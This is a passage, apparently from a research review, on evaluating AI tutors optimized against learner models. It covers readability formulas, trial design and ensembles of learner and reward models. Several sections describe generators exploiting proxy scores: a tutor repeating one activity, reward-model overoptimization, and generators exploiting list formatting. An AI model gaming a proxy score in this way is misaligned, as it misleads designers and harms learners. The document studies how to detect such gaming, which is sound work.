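The repair was modest because the learner in the new score moves from novice to informed on a fixed schedule, even if the tutor's plan teaches nothing. A full learner model makes progress depend on the lesson. The rescoring also used plans from a model trained on the old index, so it doesn't show what a tutor trained on the new one would write.

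### Readability formulas

Unlike the rubric study, readability formulas provide a measure that predicted people's results before anyone wrote text to satisfy it. They estimate the school grade at which readers can understand a text, usually from sentence length and word difficulty. *Conceptual and Empirical Bases of Readability Formulas*, by Anderson and Davison (1986), describes an early formula from 1928, based on 700 books that 37,000 children had said they liked. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the average reading scores of the children who liked each book. Later formulas accounted for 60% to 80% or more of the variation in results averaged by grade.

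Anderson and Davison think these figures overstate how well the formulas work, because averaging hides the differences between readers and because texts ranging from first primers to high-school physics are easy to rank. When researchers repeated one analysis with only seventh-graders and texts suitable for them, the share of variation explained fell from more than 80% to between 20% and 40%. That narrower task is closer to a generator's task of choosing between versions of the same lesson.

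People began writing to readability formulas because they had too much text to test on readers, and designers now optimize against learner models for the same reason. Duffy and U'Ren (1982), in *The Role of Word Difficulty and Sentence Length in Text Comprehension*, report that the US Navy was adding or revising 400,000 pages of technical manuals a year. Military specifications increasingly required writers to reach a set formula score. Armbruster, Osborn and Davison (1985) report that publishers also used the formulas for schoolbooks, although the formulas ignore how familiar the content is and how well the author has organized it.

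Duffy and U'Ren tested whether such editing helps readers. They rewrote eight passages from a standard reading test under strict rules, replacing uncommon words, breaking up complex sentences, or both.

| Version | Words per sentence | Grade level by formula |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.3 | 11.5 |
| Easier words | 22.0 | 10.1 |
| Simpler sentences | 9.8 | 7.3 |
| Both | 10.2 | 5.5 |

Duffy and U'Ren then ran five experiments on male Navy recruits. In the first, 230 recruits saw the questions before they read. Easier words raised the share of correct answers from 60.0% to 63.3%, and simpler sentences made no significant difference. In the second, 571 recruits worked under severe time pressure, and easier words raised the weaker readers' scores from 26.0% to 30.7%. In the third, 124 recruits filled in missing words, and none of the revisions had a significant effect. Across all five experiments,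 the only benefit they found large enough to matter in practice came from easier words alone, for weak readers who saw the questions only after handing back the text.

The formula was wrong about both which edit would help and how much. Simplifying the sentences lowered the predicted level by more than four grades but helped nobody, while using easier words lowered it by only 1.4 grades and produced the few gains there were. Those gains may be overstated, because Duffy and U'Ren also simplified the words in the multiple-choice questions. Unlike the educators' ratings, these results measure readers' understanding, though mostly while the text was in front of them or soon after.

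A readability formula can predict difficulty well and still be a poor guide to reducing it. Anderson and Davison argue that a text full of unfamiliar words is usually about an unfamiliar topic, and that the topic is what makes it hard. Replacing the words doesn't change the topic. Duffy and U'Ren suggest that conscientious writers use short words and simple sentences, but also organize their material and give examples. Short sentences in existing texts are therefore a sign of that other care, but they stop being one when a writer shortens sentences to meet a target.

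Some edits improve the score but make the text harder to understand. Splitting a sentence often removes a connecting word, so the reader has to guess the connection. Anderson and Davison give the example "I moved the switch. The lights went off." This could mean that moving the switch turned the lights off, or that the speaker moved it because they had gone off. Adding "because" in the right place makes the meaning clear but the sentence longer.

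They also cite two experiments in which the formula would have picked the wrong version. In a 1979 study of jury instructions, edits meant to improve the readability score did not improve recall and sometimes worsened it. Edits that clarified the main points improved recall but hardly changed the score. In a 1984 study, researchers revised two stories for third-graders by clarifying vague pronouns and explaining how events were related. Both strong and weak readers remembered more of the central content, although a formula rated the new versions one grade harder.

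Davison and Kantor reached a similar conclusion in 1982 from a case study of texts that editors had adapted to a target reading level. The best adaptations came from editors who worked as conscientious writers and didn't try to fit a readability formula. Some of their changes, such as putting ideas in a logical order or allowing for what readers already knew, could not have been made to improve the formula's score. Davison and Kantor called for experiments to find out what makes a text readable, which their case study could not settle.

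### Accurate predictions, different decisions

A formula that predicts grade-level averages can fail when used for editing because predicting results and choosing changes require different information. A model can often predict a student's answer from the student's ability and the question's difficulty. But a designer choosing a lesson has to know how much each lesson would change the answer, and that effect may be too small to show up in the model's overall accuracy.

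Suppose that 62% of students answer a question correctly after lesson A and 58% after lesson B, with half the students taking each. A standard measure of accuracy is the root-mean-square error, roughly the typical gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that predicts both percentages exactly has an error of 0.489, while one that swaps them, and so always recommends the worse lesson, has an error of 0.491.

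Two papers from 2015 found large differences of this kind in models that real tutoring systems use or could use. *From Predictive Models to Instructional Policies* (Rollinson and Brunskill) fitted three student models to records of 3,292 students learning algebra, covering 505 skills. The models were Bayesian knowledge tracing, the additive factor model and the performance factor model. The additive factor model predicts from the student's general ability, the skill's difficulty and the number of exercises so far, ignoring whether the answers were right. The performance factor model counts right and wrong answers separately. The errors of all three models were between 0.353 and 0.374. For comparison, the error of knowledge tracing alone varied from 0.353 to 0.366 depending on which fifth of the data the researchers held back for testing.

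Rollinson and Brunskill then applied the same rule to all three models, which stops practice on a skill when another exercise is very unlikely to change the predicted chance of a right answer by 0.01 or more. The rule gave no practice on 6% of the skills with knowledge tracing, 26% with the performance factor model and 59% with the additive factor model. For one skill in plotting points, it gave about 7 exercises with knowledge tracing and about 21 with the performance factor model. For a skill in solving inequalities, it gave about 11 with knowledge tracing and none with the performance factor model.

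The stopping rule causes some of this. The additive factor model makes the same prediction for a student with ten right answers as for one with ten wrong answers, so its predictions tend to move slowly. Under that model, a student's chance of a right answer on a skill might start at 50% and rise by less than one percentage point with each exercise, yet reach 82% after fifty. The rule would stop practice before the first exercise, even though the model predicts a large gain from all fifty. Rollinson and Brunskill tested no policies on students, so we don't know which model, if any, gave the right amount of practice. The three amounts differ too much for more than one to be right, and the models' accuracy gave hardly any hint of which.

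González-Brenes and Huang, in *Your model is predictive*, constructed a more extreme case from the records of a mathematics program with 25,000 students. They kept only the skills for which their fitted model showed no benefit from earlier right answers. On those skills, the model still had an AUC of 0.85, which is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would score 0.50. The model scored this well only because it predicted more right answers on easier skills. It would be useless to a generator because it predicts that practice makes no difference.

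They also compared two ways of dividing the same exercises into skills. A division into 90 skills had a higher AUC than a division into 27 (0.74 against 0.69). But a tutor using the 90-skill division would have assigned 88.1 exercises per student instead of 55.7, and students' recorded accuracy after the point where the tutor would have stopped was lower (36% against 41%). Choosing by AUC would have meant 58% more exercises with no sign of more learning. These results were reconstructed from old records, not measured in an experiment. The 90-skill division may also cover distinctions that students need to practise, which average accuracy would not show.

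### Checks before training

The repetitive lesson plan would have been easy to catch. There are 432 combinations of learner conditions with 20 options to score for each, so a short program could have listed the highest-scoring plan for every kind of learner before any training began. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz recommend that anyone who publishes a score for tutors also publish its highest-scoring output. If that output is one activity repeated five times or the same template for every learner, the score is unsafe to optimize.

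Nobody can list every lesson that a language model might write, but designers can run a small search against the learner model, read the highest-scoring lessons, and repeat with a larger search. If any of those lessons is absurd, that proves the learner model is unsafe to optimize against. Sensible lessons are only mildly reassuring, since a larger search may still find a rare fault.

Tracking properties that the score leaves out also helps. In the lesson plans, the share of choices that matched the most common option rose from 49% before training to 100% after it. That increase alone would have revealed the problem, without any human ratings. This measure has to stay out of the reward, because a generator rewarded for variety could shuffle the options at random. The overlap between the explanations and the learner's description also fell sharply, which would have been a second warning.

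An average score can hide a decline in one of the properties it includes. For the 200 new learners, the trained model always chose repeated practice as the mental task, whatever the learner's knowledge or stage. The index for that choice fell from 0.24 to 0.04, about the level expected from random choice, while the overall index rose from 0.30 to 0.42. Evaluators can detect such a loss by reporting each part of the score separately, or by giving the tutor pairs of learners who differ in one respect and checking whether its choices differ.

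Designers can also include the suspicious artifacts in the validation. The educators hardly agreed with one another when nearly all the plans looked good, but agreed noticeably more once the set contained bad ones. Including a few plans built to maximize the index in the first round would have exposed the conflict between the index and the educators before anyone trained a tutor.

Inspection works best when the optimized artifact looks absurd, but Duffy and U'Ren's simplified passages looked reasonable. They had short sentences and familiar words, and an editor who compared them with the originals would probably have approved them. Only the recruits' answers showed that the passages were scarcely easier to understand.

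## How should optimized artifacts be tested on people?

A held-out human test measures what people learn from an artifact, and its results are not used to train the generator or fit the learner model. The nearest example for an optimized artifact is a five-month Python course in ten Taipei high schools, described in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). A program chose the difficulty of each student's next practice problem. Its learner model predicted how many serious attempts a student would need, a number that starts high and falls with practice towards a minimum. Before each problem, the program simulated many sequences of difficulty levels, found the one with the best predicted result and assigned a problem at that sequence's first level.

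Chung and colleagues randomly assigned students to either these sequences or a fixed order from easy to hard. Both groups had the same lectures and chatbot. At the end, students took a written exam without devices, and outside graders marked it. Among the 770 students analyzed, those with the optimized sequences scored 0.15 standard deviations higher.

### The steps of the test

Researchers first write down which test will count, when people will take it and whom they will exclude from the analysis. Otherwise, they could report whichever result looks best. If a trial measures five unrelated outcomes and the optimized lessons are no better than the others, there is still a 12% chance that at least one outcome will significantly favour the optimized lessons. The choice of outcome can also determine whether a trial finds a benefit. In Taipei, both groups completed almost the same number of practice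 problems, so a trial that counted completed problems would have found none.

Next, they randomly assign people to at least three versions: the optimized artifact, one that the same generator produced before optimization, and a good one made by people. Comparing the first two isolates the effect of optimization. Comparing the optimized artifact with the human-made one shows whether the generator is worth using, since optimization can improve a bad lesson without making it good. The Taipei trial had only two groups. Its fixed order was a sensible human-made baseline, but no group had a sequence that adapted by a simple rule, such as giving a harder problem after every quick success. So we can't tell how much of the gain came from optimizing against the learner model and how much came simply from adapting to the student.

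The largest of the recent trials, *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), also lacked a group that practised alone. It gave 2,383 people a pre-test and a post-test of questions like those on the GRE, an American admissions exam for graduate school. In between, people spent an hour with an AI tutor, with a human tutor or watching unrelated videos. AI tutoring raised scores by 6.15 percentage points more than the videos did, but some of that gain may come from the practice rather than from the tutor.

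After a delay, everyone takes a test without help, on problems that were not in the lesson. A week is long enough for people to forget a good deal, but a school term is better if what they learned is meant to last.

Finally, designers should keep both the test questions and the results out of training. Northcutt and colleagues commissioned new questions because language models may have learned the old ones. They showed the tutors each student's mistakes on the pre-test but never showed them the post-test. Even if no program receives the scores, the results can influence training through the designers, who might see a disappointing result, raise the penalty for giving away answers, retrain the tutor and test it again with the same questions. Designers who want human data for refitting the learner model need to collect it from people who aren't in the test.

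### Which outcome to trust

A delayed test on new problems is the best of the four common outcome measures, followed by an immediate test, expert ratings and learners' preferences. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research on language-model tutors, similarly ranks transfer and delayed retention highest, then measured learning gains, with ratings of teaching quality well below both.

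*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) describes a trial with 165 pupils in five British schools who used Eedi, a mathematics platform. After a wrong answer, a pupil received either a prewritten hint or a chat with a tutor. The tutor was either a person or LearnLM, a language model whose messages a person checked before they were sent.

| Share answering correctly | Hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with supervision |
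|---|---|---|---|
| Same question again | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Human tutors beat hints by 26 points on the repeated question, but by less than 5 on the next topic. A tutor who gave away the answer would also do very well on the repeated question. LearnLM's lead over human tutors on the next topic is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 12.4 points.

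Better results during practice can even be followed by worse results later. Northcutt and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Bastani and colleagues, in which unrestricted AI help improved high-school students' practice in mathematics but lowered their later performance without it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern outside an experiment. It compares mathematics problems that students can easily hand to an AI with problems that are hard to hand over. In supervised tests without AI, the odds of a right answer on the first kind fell by 25% relative to the second over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared. For a question that 75% of students used to get right, this would mean a fall to 69%. Since nobody assigned students to use AI, other differences between the two kinds of problem could explain part of the decline.

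Expert ratings are cheaper than tests and detect some faults that tests miss, such as a false reason for a correct chess move or a plan that repeats one activity five times. But they are a poor substitute for measuring learning. In a second study for *StudentBench*, 51 expert tutors made 2,028 comparisons of AI lesson plans and practice problems. Some AI tutors with low rankings produced learning gains on a par with human tutoring. Northcutt and colleagues suspect that these tutors' quick replies encouraged students to practise more, which an expert could not have noticed from reading a lesson plan. Experts may also overlook missing steps, as simulated students do.

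Learners' own ratings measure how helpful a lesson felt. In *TACT* (2026), 50 people each held four short English-learning conversations with different tutors and rated them from 1 to 7. A specially trained tutor scored 0.39 points higher on average than the model it was built from. The gain was largest for encouragement (0.58) and smallest for helping learners correct themselves (0.20). A generator might raise such ratings with praise and easy questions.

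| Outcome | Exploits it can expose | Exploits it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed test on new problems | Leaked answers, cramming, skipped steps | Teaching only the kinds of problem on the test; putting learners off the subject |
| Immediate test on new problems | Leaked answers, skipped steps | Cramming and other gains that fade |
| Expert rating | False explanations, obvious leaks, repetition | Steps that only a beginner would need; questions and praise that imitate good teaching |
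| Learner's preference | Tedious or discouraging lessons | Leaked answers, flattery, false explanations that sound convincing |

None of the four is enough alone. A sensible plan makes the delayed test the primary outcome and uses the other three to find out why people did well or badly on it.

### How many people

Let d be the true difference between two groups, in standard deviations of the test score. To have an 80% chance of detecting it (80% power) at the two-sided 5% level, each group needs about

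n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d².

Detecting an effect of 0.5 requires 63 people per group, and detecting an effect of 0.2 requires 393. With three groups, the totals are 189 and 1,179. Detecting an effect of 0.15, as in Taipei, requires 698 per group, but Chung and colleagues had about 385. Adjusting for students' backgrounds made their estimate somewhat more precise, but if the true effect is 0.15, a trial like theirs would still detect it only about 60% of the time.

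Adjusting for a pre-test can reduce these numbers. If pre-test and final scores correlate at r, the adjustment multiplies the required sample by 1 − r². With r = 0.7, 393 people per group becomes about 200. Assigning whole classes instead of individuals increases the required sample, because classmates tend to have similar scores. With classes of 25 and a tenth of the variation lying between classes, each group needs 3.4 times as many people.

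People also drop out, especially before a delayed test. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports randomized trials of Medly, an AI tutor, in GCSE science, which English pupils are examined on at about 16. Of the 929 students who took the pre-test, 644 took the post-test. Students given Medly scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than those who revised as usual.

However, 33.2% of the control group dropped out, compared with 27.7% of the Medly group. Medly may have kept some students in the study who would otherwise have left. By a rough calculation, the effect on everyone else would be only 0.18 if those students were all among Medly's highest scorers, and 0.48 if they were all among its lowest. The effect is positive in both cases, but the uncertainty from this modest difference in dropout is about as large as the usual statistical uncertainty. Researchers who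 expect to lose 30% of their participants should therefore recruit about 560 people per group to finish with 393, and try hard to bring everyone back for the test.

To show that an optimized lesson is as good as a human-made one, designers need more than a nonsignificant difference, because small trials seldom find a significant one. Northcutt and colleagues decided that a gap of less than 0.25 standard deviations, or 4.09 percentage points, would count as equivalent. AI tutoring came out 0.58 points behind human tutoring, with a 90% interval from −2.18 to 1.03, well inside that range. If two lessons are truly equal, a test with this margin needs around 275 people per group for 80% power.

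### Testing several checkpoints

A single test at the end of training can show that uptake is low, but not when it started to fall. Suppose a generator's proxy score rises throughout training, while human uptake, in standard deviations above the untrained version, is 0.20 after a quarter of the training, 0.25 halfway and 0.05 at the end. The learner model is useful for the first half of training, and the designers could keep the halfway version. But if they test only the final version, they will find almost no benefit and might conclude that the learner model is useless.

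So designers should save copies of the generator during training (checkpoints) and test several, including the untrained one. They should space the checkpoints by how much the outputs have changed rather than by training time, because a generator can change little for days and then change quickly. Detecting the fall from 0.25 to 0.05 requires 393 people for each of those two versions. If that is too expensive, a smaller test of checkpoints from the start, middle and end of training can at least reveal a large reversal.

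Researchers should test all the checkpoints in the same period on people from the same pool. *StudentBench* added new AI tutors as companies released them, so later tutors may have taught somewhat different students. Random assignment cannot remove differences between students who joined at different times.

### Choosing a winner

Comparing checkpoints brings back the winner's curse, this time because of luck in the human samples.

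Suppose designers test 20 equally good versions on separate groups. The highest of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.87, so the best result will overstate that version's true uptake by about 1.87 standard errors on average. With 63 people per version, the standard error is 0.126 standard deviations, and the winner will look about 0.24 standard deviations better than it is. With 393 people per version, the overstatement is still 0.09. If each version also had its own control group and none of them worked, there would be a 40% chance that at least one significantly beat its control group.

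Designers should test the best-scoring version again on new people, with new questions if possible, and report only the second result. Screening 20 versions on 63 people each takes 1,260 people, and a final comparison that can detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations takes another 786. The same rule applies when designers test one version at a time, because changing the reward after each trial and stopping when a result looks good also selects the best of several.

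Northcutt and colleagues report that the best AI tutor beat the human tutors' average in five of the seven areas of the GRE. They tested 13 AI tutors in each section of the exam, with an average of 87 sessions per tutor in the quantitative section. Even if all 13 taught equally well, chance would put the highest average gain in that section roughly 3 percentage points above the true one. Chance has a larger effect in each area, which has fewer questions than a whole section. The main comparison avoids this problem by pooling all the AI tutors, but we would need a fresh sample to know whether the leader in any one area really teaches better than people.

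### Has anyone tested a tutor trained on a simulated student?

Adak and colleagues classified 88 studies of language-model tutoring published up to August 2026. Of these, 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching, but only 10 measured learning in people, and only one of those 10 measured transfer or delayed retention. Many of the other papers were about methods of evaluation or simulation and made no claim that anyone learned. But of the 34 studies that reported some effect on a learner or a task, 24 did not measure human learning.

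The gap is widest for optimized tutors. Adak and colleagues list 15 studies that trained or optimized a tutor, and only one, the Taipei trial, measured human learning. They list 14 studies with a simulated student, and none measured human learning.

These counts are not exact. Tio, Sinha and Varakantham (2026), in *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?*, trained a program entirely on simulated students, but Adak and colleagues counted the study in neither group. The program decides which subtopic a tutor should cover next, and a language model then asks the questions. In the training simulation, the chance that a student responds well at the nth exchange on a subtopic is

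min(n/k, 1),

where k is a hidden number for that subtopic. The chance is zero until the student has mastered everything the subtopic depends on. If k = 5, for example, the third exchange succeeds 60% of the time. The program earns 10 points when the student masters the whole topic and loses 0.1 for every exchange before that.

Tio and colleagues then had a language model play the student, and their tutor brought it to full mastery more often and in fewer exchanges than the alternatives, including leading general-purpose models. The result shows that the program plans well if students learn roughly as the formula describes. But in the formula, a confusing question helps as much as a clear one, and students never forget a subtopic. The evaluation used a more realistic student, but the model that wrote the tutor's questions also judged the replies, so a mistake it made in both roles could be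 counted as mastery. No people took part, so we don't know whether a person would finish such a course or still remember the early material by the end.

Recent trials with people have not filled this gap. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) surveys experiments from 2023 to 2026, most of which tested students without help. One retested its 69 programming students a week later. But these experiments compared access to AI with no AI, so they cannot show whether a particular kind of training made a tutor better.

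The larger trials did not test training on simulated students either. Northcutt and colleagues gave general-purpose models two sets of instructions and did not train them. The companies that made the models may have used simulated students, but the trial did not examine this. The paper on the British trial describes LearnLM as a model fine-tuned for teaching dialogue, and that description does not mention simulated students. In the Taipei trial, the researchers gave the chatbot only instructions and optimized the order of the practice problems.

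The Taipei result is therefore good evidence that optimizing against a learner model can help people over several months, at least when the program chooses among four levels of difficulty. It is weak evidence about tutors that write their own sentences and learned what to write from a simulated student. The size of the proxy error for those tutors is still unknown.

The British trial suggests one likely error. Human supervisors changed about a quarter of LearnLM's messages, and 44% of their changes were to the pace, mostly to avoid exasperating the pupil. Several supervisors described pupils who lost patience when asked yet another guiding question after they had found the answer. Simulated students rarely lose patience, so training on them would not teach a tutor to stop asking. The trial's good results came from LearnLM and its supervisors together, and might have been worse without the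 supervision.

### Averages that hide harm

A lesson can help most people and harm a minority for whom the learner model is wrong. Suppose that an optimized lesson raises scores by 0.30 standard deviations for 80% of learners and lowers them by 0.20 for the rest. The average effect is

0.8 × 0.30 − 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.20.

A trial with 393 people per group has an 80% chance of detecting this benefit. But only about 79 people in each group belong to the minority, so the trial has a 24% chance of detecting the harm to them. The most likely outcome is that the trial detects the benefit and misses the harm. To have an 80% chance of detecting the harm, researchers would need 393 members of the minority in each group. Recruiting at random would take 1,965 people per group to reach that number, so recruiting extra people from the minority is far cheaper.

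To do that, designers have to know in advance which minority to look for. The learner model's errors are a good guide. Before the trial, designers can compare its predictions with old records separately for beginners, second-language speakers and other groups, and choose the one or two groups it predicts worst. They should name these groups in the plan, along with the outcome.

The guess can still be wrong, as the Taipei trial illustrates. The learner model assumed that students learn more from harder problems, and the optimized sequences contained harder problems on average. In a pilot study with only 28 students in the analysis, harder problems seemed to help those who already knew some Python but not the beginners, so one might have expected the sequences to hurt beginners' learning. In the trial, beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations, while students with earlier experience gained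 0.008.

Chung and colleagues describe the effect on experienced students as negligible. From the figures they report, the 95% interval for that group runs from a loss to a gain of about 0.2 standard deviations. The sequences may have had no effect on these students, but the trial was too small to rule out harm as large as the benefit to the beginners.

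## Do several learner models protect better than one?

A trial with people takes hundreds of participants, so designers can test only a few artifacts that way, but they can check an artifact on a second learner model in minutes. If an artifact scores high because of a fault in the first model, it will probably score lower on a second model that makes different mistakes. The second model adds very little if it shares the first one's mistakes.

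### The Robust Evaluation Matrix

Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill (2017), in *Robust Evaluation Matrix*, turned this idea into a routine check on policies for choosing a student's next activity. Each row of the matrix is a policy, and each column is a student model fitted to existing records. Designers simulate every policy on every model and enter the predicted results. A policy tends to look best in the column of the model that produced it, so the other columns matter more. Here is an invented matrix with predicted scores on a test out of 16:

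| Policy | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 8.4 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| Optimized on model 1 | 13.5 | 7.4 | 7.3 |
| Optimized on model 3 | 8.5 | 8.4 | 10.7 |

A designer with only model 1 would expect its policy to beat the fixed order by 5.1 points, but the other two models predict it would do 0.9 points worse than the fixed order. The policy from model 3 beats the fixed order in every column, though by only 0.1 points in two of them.

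Doroudi and colleagues tried the matrix on two experiments whose outcomes they already knew. The first was their own test of a fractions tutor with over 300 pupils. They had simulated the new policy on a single model beforehand, and it predicted an advantage that the pupils' results did not show. The matrix would have cast doubt on that prediction. The second came from earlier research on teaching concepts with chosen examples. The matrix supported the optimized teaching, and people had generally learned faster from it than from random examples. Both cases are encouraging, but it is easier to pick a revealing set of models when the outcome is known.

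In a harder test, they used the matrix to choose a policy for a second experiment with the fractions tutor. This policy started with the problems that earlier pupils had finished fastest and skipped any problem whose skills the pupil had probably mastered. The student models predicted that it would beat the baseline by 0.31 to 2.23 points out of 16, and most predicted a lead of at least one point. In the experiment, which had 220 pupils, the new policy's group averaged 7.97 and the baseline group 8.12. The new policy's group had started lower, so it gained slightly more (1.55 points against 1.32), but the difference was not significant.

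All the student models used times per problem from old records. Pupils in those records had usually practised a lot before they reached the quick problems, which may be why they solved them quickly. When the new policy put the same problems first, pupils took much longer over them. Every column contained this mistake, so comparing the columns could not reveal it. The new pupils also differed from the earlier ones, and in simulations run afterwards the predicted advantage was much smaller for one school district.

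The lowest prediction, an advantage of 0.31 points, was close to the observed difference in gains of 0.23. A designer who believed that prediction might not have run the experiment. If the test scores had a standard deviation of 4 points, which is a guess, detecting an advantage that small would take about 2,600 pupils per group.

Checking a policy on more than one model has a better record with flashcards. Before Lindsey and colleagues tested a vocabulary scheduler in 2014, simulations had shown that its simple rule was close to optimal under two different models of memory. In the experiment, the scheduler did better than reasonable alternatives. But both models came from decades of memory research, which may explain the success just as well as the cross-check does.

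### Three ways to combine the scores

Designers can read a matrix by eye, but a training algorithm needs one number for each artifact. Suppose k learner models give an artifact the scores M₁, …, M_k. Three common ways to combine them are:

- the mean, A = (M₁ + … + M_k)/k;
- the minimum, min(M₁, …, M_k);
- the mean minus a multiple of the spread, A − cS, where S is the standard deviation of the k scores and the designers choose c.

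With c = 1, each rule picks a different policy from the invented matrix:

| Policy | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 8.3 | 8.2 | **8.2** |
| Optimized on model 1 | **9.4** | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| Optimized on model 3 | 9.2 | **8.4** | 8.1 |

If the models' scores are averaged, a large error in one model can outweigh lower scores from the others. A fault that adds 10 points to one of five scores raises the mean by 2 if the other four stay the same.

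Using the minimum score across models favors artifacts that no model scores low. A fault that inflates one model's score has no effect unless that score was the lowest. But the most pessimistic model then determines the result, and that model may be wrong. The earlier knowledge-tracing model with simple forgetting predicted 0.49 for cramming and 0.45 for spaced practice. Suppose a better memory model predicts 0.50 for cramming and 0.60 for spacing. The minimum is 0.49 for cramming and 0.45 for spacing, so the generator learns to cram, whereas the mean would have favored spacing. The models' scores must also be on a common scale, because otherwise a model that scores every lesson low would always set the minimum.

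Subtracting the spread rewards agreement among the models, so it penalizes an unusually high rating as heavily as an unusually low one. In the matrix, it ranks the fixed order above a policy that all three models rate higher, because model 3's much higher rating of that policy widens the spread. With c = 0.5, the policy from model 3 would be chosen.

Much of the evidence on these rules comes from reward models, which score a language model's answers. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained several reward models on judgments from a larger one, which also stood in for the true goal. Overoptimization is the stage at which a higher score goes with a worse result. Using the models' lowest score, or their mean score minus a multiple of the variance, almost eliminated overoptimization when the researchers selected the best of many answers,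 and reduced it in reinforcement learning.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that reward models that were about equally accurate on ordinary answers gave very different scores once a generator had trained on one of them. Combining several models helped, especially when they differed in pretraining, the first stage of learning from general text, rather than only in the final stage of training. But all the models in an ensemble gave higher scores to some of the same features, such as list formatting, and the generators exploited those.

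### The limit on averaging

A short calculation shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose each of k learner models has an error with variance s², and the errors of any two models have correlation r. Split each error into a part that all the models share, with variance rs², and a part of its own, with variance (1 − r)s². Averaging leaves the shared part as it was and divides the variance of the separate parts by k. The variance of the mean's error is therefore

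s²(r + (1 − r)/k).

At r = 0.6 and k = 5, this is 0.68s². It never falls below 0.6s², however many models the designers add.

In the earlier example of choosing the best of 100 artifacts, uptake and error both had a variance of 1. Averaging several learner models changes the expected result as follows:

| Learner models | Error variance | Winner's score | Winner's uptake | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
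| One | 1.00 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Five, r = 0.6 | 0.68 | 3.25 | 1.93 | 1.32 |
| Very many, r = 0.6 | 0.60 | 3.17 | 1.98 | 1.19 |
| Five, r = 0 | 0.20 | 2.75 | 2.29 | 0.46 |

Five models with correlated errors remove about a quarter of the overstatement, and a thousand would remove only a third. Two models whose errors have a correlation below 0.2 reduce the overstatement more than any number of models with a correlation of 0.6. A designer who uses one language model to simulate the student would therefore gain more from adding a memory model fitted to human data than from adding four more language models.

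Taking the minimum score or penalizing spread also fails to correct a fault that every model shares. If the fault adds 10 points to an artifact's score under each model, the mean and the minimum both rise by 10 and the spread stays the same.

Designers cannot work out r by comparing the models. Two models may agree because both are right or because both are wrong, and only results from people can show which. The value of 0.6 is an assumption. Even a measured value would come from artifacts people had already tried, and the models could share more of their errors on artifacts a generator finds later.

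Language models that play students are likely to be highly correlated, because they learned from much of the same text and their developers trained most of them to be cooperative and correct. Copies of one model given different student descriptions share even more. The same applies to judges. In the experiment by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, the tutor needed four favourable verdicts, but all four came from one language model.

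Changing only a learner model's random start and training sample produces some diversity. *EVOL* (2026) tests this with programs that recommend a path through a course, trained on a neural knowledge-tracing model. It replaced that model with four others of the same design, each trained from a different random start on a different part of the records. The new models predicted answers about as well as the original (an AUC of 0.700 to 0.708, against 0.704), but their estimates of individual students' progress had a rank correlation of only 0.62. All the recommendation methods did worse on the new models, so some of each program's score had depended on accidents of one training run. Averaging over several runs would reduce that part of the error, but it cannot correct whatever the models' shared design leaves out.

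### When different kinds of model disagree

Models with different designs have fewer errors in common, but they often recommend different tutoring policies. *RankCert* (Kadir, 2026) compared five kinds of student model, including Bayesian knowledge tracing and the performance factor model. After calibration on 590,000 answers from 5,000 learners, all five passed a check on how well they predicted further answers. Kadir then simulated eight tutoring policies in four invented subject areas. Two models picked the same best policy 27% to 46% of the time, depending on the subject area. Random picks would agree 12.5% of the time.

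The models' accuracy did little to settle these disagreements. How well a model fitted the learners' answers correlated only weakly with how well its ranking of the tutors agreed with others (0.14 on average). Simulating 300 students instead of 30 reduced the random noise in each model's predictions, but the models still differed.

Kadir's procedure picks a policy only if the evidence from several models is strong, and otherwise reports that there is not enough evidence to choose. The policy must have the best average across the models, have at least a 50% chance of being the best, keep its lead when any one model is left out, and meet some further conditions. Kadir tried the procedure in 1,280 simulated settings, in each of which one kind of model stood in for the real students and the procedure could use only the other four. In 77% of the settings, leaving out one of the four made the policy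 lose its lead. Three quarters of the settings were deliberately difficult, but a third of the easy ones also failed this check.

The procedure picked a policy in only 48 settings. Kadir scored each pick by how far it fell short of the best policy, and assigned a fixed loss of 0.01 for declining to choose. The average loss was 0.0098, compared with 0.0164 for always following a single model. Nearly all of this advantage came from declining, since a rule that always declined would have had a loss of 0.0100. The advantage would disappear if the loss for declining were above about 0.017.

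When the procedure did pick a policy, the average shortfall was 0.0046, compared with 0.0044 for a rule that followed a single model only when that model was confident. Using several models therefore didn't improve the choices in this benchmark. It did show how rarely a single model's recommendation was secure, which is useful to a designer who can then test the leading policies on people. Kadir recruited no learners, and warns that models with a shared fault can agree and still be wrong.

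### Keeping a model out of training

Designers can train the generator on some learner models and hold another back as a check. If the training score rises while the score on the held-back model stalls, the generator has probably found an error specific to the models it trained on. Holding models back lowers uptake only slightly when the models' errors are correlated. With r = 0.6, training on three models instead of five lowers the uptake of the best of 100 artifacts from 1.93 to 1.90 and leaves two models for checking.

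The held-out model can reveal only the errors it does not share. Suppose designers pick the best of 100 artifacts by one model's score, then check it on a second model whose errors correlate with the first's at 0.6. On average, the chosen artifact scores 3.55 on the first model and 2.84 on the second, but its true uptake is 1.77. The check therefore reveals 40% of the first model's overstatement. In general, the share revealed is 1 − r, where r is the correlation between the two models' errors.

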